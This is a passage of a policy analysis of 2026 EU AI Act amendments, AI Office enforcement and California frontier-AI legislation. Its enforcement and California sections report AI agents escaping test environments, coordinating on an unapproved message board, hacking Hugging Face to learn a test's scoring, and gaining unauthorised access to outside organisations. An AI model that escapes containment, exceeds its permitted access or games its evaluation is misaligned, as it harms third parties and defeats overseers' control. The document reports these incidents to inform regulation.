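The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The companies that signed the July 2025 letter had asked for a two-year delay.

The delay will affect some systems long after it ends, because a system already on the market when the rules begin has to comply only if its maker later changes its design significantly. Suppose a company launches a program for ranking job applicants in October 2027. Under the original timetable, the program would have had to meet the high-risk rules before launch. Under the new one, the company can keep selling the same program after December 2027 without meeting them, and the copies it has already sold are exempt too.

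Software companies change their products often, so many will lose this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a private company with a stable product could avoid the rules indefinitely, and the postponement gives it up to 16 more months to put that product on the market. The postponement therefore narrows the scope of the rules as well as delaying them.

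### Narrower rules for some products

The regulation also changes which parts of a product count as safety components. A part now performs a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only improves convenience or performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, the high-risk rules would normally not cover software that shortens waiting times, but would still cover software that stops the doors closing on a passenger.

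This is a fairly modest change because of the exception for dangerous failures. However, companies still classify their own products and have a reason to describe borderline functions as conveniences.

The change for machinery is larger. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to it. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

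*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives an example of what could go wrong in the meantime. A forklift that uses AI to detect people and brake fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may follow the AI Act's technical standards until the new requirements arrive, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

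The high-risk rules for other products will not begin until August 2028 either, which narrows the gap between them and machinery. If the Commission meets its deadline for the machinery rules, which have not yet been written, forklift drivers will be protected no later than hospital patients. If it is late, the AI Act's own requirements will not protect workers in the meantime, because they do not apply to machinery.

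The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where other product laws already give at least the same protection as the AI Act. It can then lift the duplicate requirements, provided that overall protection does not fall. Whether this simplifies the law without weakening it depends on how strictly the Commission judges two rules to be equivalent.

### Reliefs for smaller companies

The Act already made some allowances for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extends several of them to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown that category but are not yet large. For example, small mid-caps can use a simplified form for technical documentation.

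Maximum fines for small mid-caps also fall for most breaches. The ceiling used to be the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, and is now the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with revenue of €100 million therefore faces a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million. The reduction does not cover fines for banned uses or for breaches of the general-purpose model rules.

All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies may now also simplify parts of their quality management, which previously only the smallest could do. These changes fit Draghi's original complaint, which was mainly about small companies, better than most of the regulation does.

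The amendments also give member states an extra year, until August 2027, to set up the regulatory sandboxes that Draghi had wanted to harmonise. The delay may do small companies some harm.

### Where the law became stricter

The new bans cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system for either purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of the system's design and the company has not installed reasonable safeguards.

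The second condition can apply to a general-purpose chatbot that makes images, even if its developer did not intend the abuse. Some frontier developers therefore have a new duty to prevent a specific harm. Banned practices carry the Act's highest fines, which are larger than any for breaking the general-purpose model rules.

The regulation also gives the AI Office more control over products built on general-purpose models. If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the product, the AI Office is now generally the only supervisor. It would supervise OpenAI's chatbot, for example, but a start-up that builds a legal assistant on OpenAI's model would normally answer to a national authority. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including law enforcement, border control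 and financial institutions.

Within its new area, the AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises in the EU, impose fines, and charge daily penalties until the company cooperates. Developers also benefit because they deal with one regulator instead of several. The arrangement makes it harder for member states to compete for developers by supervising them leniently. Its success depends on the AI Office having enough staff, and the Commission estimated that the new work would need 53 people.

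### The general-purpose model rules

The amendments did not change the articles that define general-purpose models with systemic risk or set out their developers' duties. They also kept the compute threshold, the maximum fines, and the date from which the AI Office could impose those fines, 2 August 2026.

In November 2025, at least one group complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk, Kroet reported. A higher threshold would have freed some developers from the frontier duties altogether, but legislators did not add one over the next eight months.

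The only amendment within the chapter on general-purpose models concerns codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the EU through a formal legal act. It can only assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. The reason given in the regulation is that codes have "limited legal effect". The change removes one way the Commission might have given the 2025 code more weight against companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, but those companies' duties under the Act have not changed.

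A few changes elsewhere in the regulation also affect frontier developers:

- Developers of any AI model may now use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. They do not have to look for it.
- Products that were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to mark the images, sound, video and text they generate as artificial. Newer products get no extra time, and Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, stresses that the Act's other transparency duties still began in August.
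- A developer that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The Omnibus adds this duty to the list of those that can lead to a fine.

The extra four months are a small concession to companies that already sell chatbots and image generators. None of the three changes reduces what a developer must do about catastrophic risk.

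### How much missing standards explain

The official reason for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed. The Act sets broad requirements. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. A harmonised standard, written by a European standards body, turns such a requirement into specific tests and procedures. If a company follows the standard, authorities presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. Without a standard, the company must work out its own method and hope that the authorities accept it.

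This is a burden, especially for a small company, but it did not make the rules impossible to apply. Caroli notes that standards are voluntary and that companies can show compliance in other ways. She considers the member states' delays more important, because the law needs national authorities to enforce it and many were not ready. The regulation gives both reasons for the postponement. The second is more awkward for the EU, because governments that had failed to set up their regulators on time then voted to postpone the rules those regulators would enforce.

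These two problems can explain why the high-risk rules did not start in August 2026, but they explain the final timetable less well. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could have started early if the standards had arrived early. The law has fixed dates, so companies will have until December 2027 even if every standard is ready by January of that year. CIO Dive reported in November 2025 that the proposal would delay the high-risk rules by 16 months, the same delay that legislators then fixed for stand-alone systems.

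Missing standards alone would support the Commission's more flexible approach. The case for fixed dates was reasonable, but it rested on business planning. A company planning a product needs to know when its duties begin, and under the proposal that would have depended on a future Commission decision.

The regulation gives other reasons for most of the remaining changes, mainly the burden on growing companies and the overlap between the AI Act and product safety law. Missing standards cannot explain these changes. A company does not need a harmonised standard to train its staff or register a product, and a lack of standards is not a reason to lower fines for medium-sized companies or move machinery to a different law.

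Developers of general-purpose models rely on the code of practice, which was ready before their duties began, so the standards argument does not apply to the frontier rules either.

### How much competitiveness explains

The Commission made the competitiveness case openly. Its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) describes simplification as a way to make the economy "more competitive and prosperous". The Commission had set a target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25 per cent by the end of 2029, and by 35 per cent for smaller companies. Because this target covers all EU laws, officials have a reason to look for burdens to cut in the AI Act, whether or not the Act is an important cause of Europe's economic problems.

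Competitiveness can therefore explain the relief for smaller companies, the softer duty on staff training and the transfer of machinery. It can also help explain the delay because, according to the regulation, applying the rules without standards would greatly increase costs. The two official reasons overlap here, since missing standards matter largely because they raise costs.

The estimated benefit was small. The Commission expected the AI proposal to save between €297 million and €433 million, out of up to €5 billion for the whole digital package. The higher figure is about $500 million at the exchange rate CIO Dive used. Draghi had found that American AI companies raised $60 billion more in venture capital than European ones in 2023. Savings on paperwork are not the same as investment, but even if companies invested every euro they saved, they would close less than 1 per cent of that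 one-year gap.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing. This is hard to accept, because several were obvious, including a shorter delay or a delay only for requirements that lacked a standard. The Commission published a staff document estimating the savings, but legislators also needed an estimate of what people would lose if the rules for hiring and credit systems started 16 months late.

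The changes reduce protection for someone who applies for a job in early 2027, although both the proposal and the law state that they do not. The original Act would have required the employer's new screening software to meet the high-risk rules by then, and the amended Act does not. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but the applicant loses the protection the high-risk rules would have added.

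### The critics

Digital-rights groups objected to reopening the Act at all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several European organisations, argues that the Commission should have supported the law with guidance, money and enforcement. It also objects that the EU rolled back safeguards before they applied. This criticism is strongest on the delay, since the Commission and the member states could have worked harder to prevent late standards and unprepared authorities.

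In November 2025, the European consumer organisation BEUC called the proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". That description does not fit the final AI regulation well. The delay helps large technology companies that sell high-risk systems, but it also helps banks, employers and medical device makers. The machinery change mostly helps manufacturers. The largest technology companies get none of the relief for small mid-caps, and they are the main companies that the AI Office will now supervise.

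Many businesses were unhappy too. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, which complained that the EU's simplification drive was too slow, costly and complicated. Martynas Barysas of the lobby group BusinessEurope said that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks.

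Those complaints concern about a dozen simplification bills, in areas from defence to farming. They don't apply well to the regulation amending the AI Act, which the EU passed in less than eight months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act itself.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo wanted the EU to reduce the high-risk duties and was disappointed that it mainly postponed them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. If the rules are too demanding for companies, they will still be too demanding in December 2027.

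Raposo is right that most of the high-risk duties survive in full. A hiring system that falls under the rules in 2028 will face nearly the same requirements as it would have in 2026. But "cosmetic" understates the other changes. The exemption for systems already on the market will permanently remove some products from the rules, the Act no longer directly regulates machinery, and the AI Office has gained real powers.

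The delay also gives companies, and anyone else who wants weaker high-risk duties, until late 2027 to argue for them. The EU has shown that it will amend the Act before its duties begin. Draghi had wanted a pause to study the drawbacks of the rules, which implies that the EU might then change them.

### Which rules did the EU weaken?

Measured against the enacted text, the Digital Omnibus weakened the rules for uses of AI and left the frontier rules intact.

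| Dimension | Rules for uses of AI | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Narrower for machinery, some product parts and systems launched during the delay | Same |
| Duty | Less paperwork for smaller companies, weaker duty on staff training, new bans | Same |
| Verification | Outside checks remain, with simpler approval for the bodies that carry them out | Same |
| Liability | Same | Same |
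| Sanction | Lower maximum fines for small mid-caps | Same |
| Timing | 12 to 16 months later for high-risk systems | Same |
| Enforcement capacity | More powers for the AI Office | Same |

The EU had passed the high-risk rules, but they had not yet taken effect, so the closest parallel is California's 1996 retreat from its electric-car quotas.

The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules also weakens checks on general-purpose models. The code no longer requires every frontier developer to assess the risk of discrimination. The high-risk rules were an obvious alternative safeguard, since they apply to hiring and credit systems, where a biased model can do the most damage. Until December 2027, a biased general-purpose model inside a hiring tool will face weaker checks under the AI Act than it would have under either the first draft of the code or the original timetable.

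For catastrophic risks there is no such gap. The competitiveness argument had less force here, probably because the frontier duties fall mostly on American companies. European manufacturers, banks and software companies would have borne much of the cost of the high-risk rules, and they could ask their own governments for relief. Most of the large Western developers had also signed the code by then, which made it difficult to argue that they could not operate under it.

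## August to December 2026: the EU begins to enforce its frontier rules

The Digital Omnibus left the EU's frontier rules almost unchanged, so how strict they are now depends on how the Commission enforces them. Developers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate them, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press explains. By early December, the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies and pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers. It had not announced any model evaluations, corrective orders or fines.

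### The new powers

Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco and ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed American officials. Anthropic was free to refuse, but technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that such access would become mandatory where necessary from August, according to Agence Europe.

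Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out the order in which the Commission would normally use its powers:

1. **Information requests.** The Commission can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, safety reports and other evidence that it complies.
2. **Evaluations.** If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it.
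3. **Corrective measures.** The Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
4. **Fines.** These can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access to a model or orders a measure. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, as often happens in EU competition cases.

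The power to evaluate models is unusually broad. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's weights, source code and the computers that run it, and for at least as much access as the developer's own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it cannot see which tests they run and train the model to pass them.

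The Commission can fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the Act's rules, disobey a corrective measure, withhold or falsify information, or refuse access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text, sets the same 3 per cent ceiling for every breach, although Christoph gives 1 per cent for withholding information or access. A developer that has broken the rules therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments made under the code of practice, which gives companies one more reason to sign the code.

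Before the Commission can fine a developer, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to ask a court to order this.

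The powers apply wherever a developer has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but they do not yet cover every model. According to PPC Land, the Commission must wait until August 2027 to enforce the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025. This exception matters less each month because frontier developers replace their models often.

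### The first inquiries

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to MLex, a spokesman said the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

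In May, Christoph had argued that the AI Office's first action would show what kind of regulator it meant to be. Sending questions to every signatory of the code, he said, would establish routine supervision, while waiting for a particular failure would suggest that the office only reacts to problems. The August requests were broad enough to look like routine supervision, although they came only weeks after two serious failures.

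In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about OpenAI agents taking over a German website. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there had been "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

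OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests on 9 October in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On the same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss of control, according to the European Commission.

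The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These details come from the news outlet Rapporteur, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

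### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Formal proceedings would face a legal obstacle. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model's release, and both companies' July incidents happened during tests. Lawyers have argued that the incidents therefore fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

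The Commission's position seems weaker for a model that was already on sale. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was on sale when it escaped, the exemption for testing before release fits it poorly. The exemption is a better defence for an unreleased model, even though the organisations it attacked had not agreed to take part in research.

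If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have a gap that California's lighter law partly fills, because SB 53's disclosure duties also cover the risks of models that large developers use internally.

### Forty people

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. If those 40 people had to read the replies from more than 30 companies, there would be little more than one person per company, and the same staff might also have to investigate incidents and test models. The Omnibus has since added to the office's work by widening its supervision of products.

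Pour Demain, a think tank, thinks the office needs at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph. Nair reported in the news site Forkast that the office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technology specialists and lawyers, with a deadline of 8 September. Experienced evaluators are scarce, and the developers want to hire them too.

### Pressure for more enforcement and for less

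Axel Voss, who had led the Parliament's work on the AI Liability Directive, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He told Politico that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology that changes so quickly. Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President von der Leyen, so she cannot easily dismiss his criticism as opposition politics.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises that interview and a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews. The Times reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, because doing so could put the EU at an economic and geopolitical disadvantage if other countries did not follow.

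In November three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the EU's national leaders to ask for full enforcement. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, who had also supported SB 1047. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where needed, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

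The request for checks is the more important of the two. The code of practice requires no audit, so a developer that runs a weak test and reports it neatly will look compliant unless the AI Office can repeat the test. The signatories also argued that enforcement would benefit European companies, and did not accept that strict rules and competitiveness conflict.

The American government opposes international AI regulation, saying it would hold back innovation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". ITIF had already argued that the Act's costs fall mainly on American companies, and formal proceedings against two of them would probably revive that complaint.

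Virkkunen responds that well-designed regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She has called the Act a strong basis for dealing with rogue agents and promised to keep enforcing it. She has also pursued an international agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. If other countries adopted similar rules, the EU would have less reason to fear that strict enforcement puts it at a disadvantage.

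Virkkunen is also in charge of making digital rules lighter. The European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement* summarises her annual progress report, in which she highlights the Omnibus proposals and promises further "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital legislation. The enforcement cases in the summary concern online platforms and member states, not AI developers, but the report covers the year to 31 July 2026 and the AI powers began two days later, so this is not evidence of reluctance to enforce them. The promise of further deep cleaning is more concerning because it could lead the EU to reopen the Act.

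### How weak enforcement dilutes a rule

A company deciding whether to comply has to consider how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of €100 billion could save €60 million a year by skipping the tests and safeguards that the Act requires. Its maximum fine is €3 billion. If it expects a 2 per cent chance of paying that fine each year, the expected cost is also €60 million, so it gains nothing by cheating. If a shortage of inspectors lowers the chance to 1 per cent, cheating gains the developer €30 million a year on average, even though the law is unchanged.

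Regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the typical fine were €300 million, the chance of paying it would have to be 20 per cent to make cheating unprofitable. These invented figures leave out damage to the company's reputation and the risk of losing market access, which could deter a large developer more than a fine would.

Regulators can also change a rule by how they interpret it during enforcement. Some developers' safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might release a less safe model if its competitors had already done so. If the AI Office accepted these clauses freely, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the office told the code's signatories in July that they could rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and safeguards.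 This reading is strict, but the office has not yet applied it to a company that disagrees.

Four months without a fine is too short a time to show that enforcement is weak. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a useful comparison. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and against TikTok, Meta and others later, but that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team that ran them was also larger and had experience from competition cases. Other evidence would be more telling:

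| What to watch | Consistent with a slow start | Sign of weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The safety unit grows as its work does | The unit stays near 40 people |
| Incomplete replies | The office demands more or fines the company | The office accepts them |
| Evaluations | Officials begin testing frontier models | Officials still rely on developers' own results after a year or two |
| Incidents | The Commission opens a case or explains why it cannot | Inquiries lapse without explanation |
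| Settlements | Companies accept binding commitments | Companies give assurances with no legal force |

On this evidence, the first four months look like a slow start. The AI Office rejected the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, demanded more, and began recruiting. It has not yet had to do anything that would cost a developer money or delay a model.

Some of these signs will be hard for outsiders to interpret. The Commission has not named the companies it questioned in August, and it could win real changes in private talks without announcing them. If it closes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases because of the research exemption, that would show a gap in the Act as passed in 2024 rather than a weakening of the rules since then.

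The evidence that competitiveness is holding back the frontier rules is also weak. The New York Times linked fears about competitiveness to the Act's implementation in general, and the clearest result was the delay to the high-risk rules. The constraints it described for the frontier rules were too few staff, too little expertise and doubt about whether the Act covers testing. But the size of the AI Office is also a political choice, and leaving it small is an easy way to be lenient with developers without having to defend that decision in public.

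## July to December 2026: California moves back towards stricter rules

In July 2026 AI agents made by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and California officials concluded that the state's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report it. By December OpenAI had asked for a broader law, Governor Newsom had revived ideas from SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, and the state had sued OpenAI. Legislators had also introduced bills that go further than SB 1047 in several respects. The Legislature will begin work on them in earnest in January 2027, and a new governor will decide whether to sign any that pass.

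### The attack on Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing two models, agents running on them escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

METR, which evaluates AI models, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring worked.

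The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the company later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model got into an outside network (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

The state said that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident", and the law defines four kinds. The table compares the attack with each definition.

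| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Does the conduct fit? | What else the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Doubtful | Death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control over a frontier model | Yes | Death or injury |
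| Deception against the developer's controls | Arguably | A materially greater catastrophic risk |

SB 53's rule on loss of control shows the gap most clearly. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the rule applies only if someone is killed or injured, and the accounts of the attack mention no deaths or injuries.

The rule on deception is more open to argument because it does not require injury. Agents that coordinate on an unapproved message board and escape a test environment could well be deceiving their developer. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so that exception probably does not apply. The last condition, that the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely, is harder to meet. OpenAI could argue that breaking into a website to learn about a test's scoring does not meet it. A critic could reply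 that agents able to do this might attack a power company next.

Perhaps for this reason, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wants to amend the law, is less certain than the state was. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is "unclear" whether the attack or any other incident of the past year had to be reported. Either way, the developer first judges whether its own accident must be reported.

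SB 53 did require OpenAI to send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. But these summaries describe what a company expects might go wrong, and by default it sends them only every three months, so they are a poor way for an emergency office to learn of an attack in progress.

### Would SB 1047 have worked better?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one, SB 1047. The bill's text mostly supports him on reporting.

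SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Its definition included a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Both descriptions fit the July attack well. The incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. OpenAI could have disputed that the attack did so, as it could under SB 53's rule on deception. However, a company unsure about the definition would have had more reason to report under SB 1047, because failing to report an incident that met the definition would have broken the law even if no one had been injured.

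A duty to report would have made the biggest difference for the other 79 incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, so the state might only have heard about it sooner. Officials could have learned of at least some of the other incidents as they happened, and might have noticed a pattern before July.

It is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its strictest duty, the ban on using or releasing an unreasonably risky model, did not apply to training and evaluation, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation in July. The bill's security duties were mainly meant to keep outsiders away from the model rather than to contain it. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might have shortened the attack once OpenAI noticed it. The yearly audits, which would have begun in 2026, might also have exposed weak containment, but an auditor visiting once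 a year could easily have missed it.

SB 1047 would not have guaranteed punishment either. The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state would have had to identify a duty that OpenAI had broken and connect that breach to damage at Hugging Face. Wiener therefore has a strong case about what the state would have known, but a weak one about what it could have stopped.

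### OpenAI asks for a broader law

On 21 August OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

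OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of an incident which, according to Constantin, covered only behaviour that might get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. An agent that escaped its test environment and altered OpenAI's own systems would not, because it would have harmed only OpenAI. An agent that reached the internet but took nothing might not qualify either. Under this definition, the state would learn of attacks on other companies but not of many earlier failures that might have warned of them.

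Even so, the request was a real change of position. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of California, but it was now asking the state to regulate models earlier in their development, when developers most want to avoid interference. The change had begun before the attack. That spring, OpenAI had supported Illinois's law requiring yearly audits.

### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

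On 18 September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend new safety rules by 16 November. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, notes that some of the ideas came from the bill he had vetoed. The agencies had to say how the state could:

- require external safety evaluators at AI companies
- require independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 already makes companies publish
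- require a "kill switch" for shutting down a dangerous model
- expand incident reporting to cover losses of control like the recent hacks.

Newsom also told agencies to speed up work on two new laws about who would do this checking. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. These laws are the only parts of California's move towards stricter rules that have become law so far. Any duty to use these assessors or auditors would have to come from later legislation.

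The report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and technical systems for governing AI, and Rob Reich, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. It made four main recommendations:

1. **State-set standards.** The state would write baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
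2. **Independent testing.** Outsiders would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
3. **Emergency shutdown.** Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown.
4. **Limits on self-improvement.** The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

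Johnson (2026) explains in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. SB 1047 would have left the decision to shut a system down with the developer, unless the attorney general persuaded a court to intervene. The limit on self-improvement has no counterpart in SB 1047.

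The recommendation on state standards departs most sharply from SB 53, the law Newsom signed in 2025. In November, he criticised President Trump by saying that leaving regulation to AI companies was like asking "the fox to guard the henhouse". But SB 53 also lets companies decide how strict their own safety plans will be, and it does not require an auditor to check them.

### The state's suit against OpenAI

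In late September, Bonta said his office was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before the governor published his recommendations. Bonta said that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests properly, and that experimental models had escaped its control and breached Hugging Face and other systems. The state alleged that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

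The suit shows that a developer could face legal consequences even though SB 53 had not required it to report the attack. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Bonta argues that existing laws apply to AI as they do to anything else. If Bonta wins, a court may set out what precautions a developer must take during testing, which the Legislature declined to do in 2025.

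A lawsuit comes after the harm, though, may take years, and depends on the state learning what happened. Bonta could draw on OpenAI's own disclosures this time, but a company that expects such a suit may disclose less unless the law requires disclosure. The suit therefore strengthens the case for compulsory reporting.

### AB 1: evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. It would amend SB 53 rather than replace it. The Speaker of the Assembly, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, which improves the bill's chances there. Its sponsors include Bonta's Department of Justice and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project.

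AB 1 would lower the threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 to 10^25 training operations, according to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills (Mowshowitz, 2026). The EU uses the same threshold, which about a dozen developers had probably crossed, according to an earlier count. The change would do a little to address Newsom's 2024 complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, although 10^25 operations is still far more than most companies can manage.

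The bill would also define large developers, which have the heaviest duties, by their spending on frontier research and development instead of their revenue. Like New York's original test, this would cover a company that spends heavily but does not yet have much revenue.

| Provision | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a frontier model | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million a year on frontier research and development |
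| Loss of control | Reportable if someone is hurt | Reportable on a wider definition that covers the summer's incidents |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Risk assessment | Developer follows its own framework and publishes results at release | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None required | Evaluators assigned by the state |
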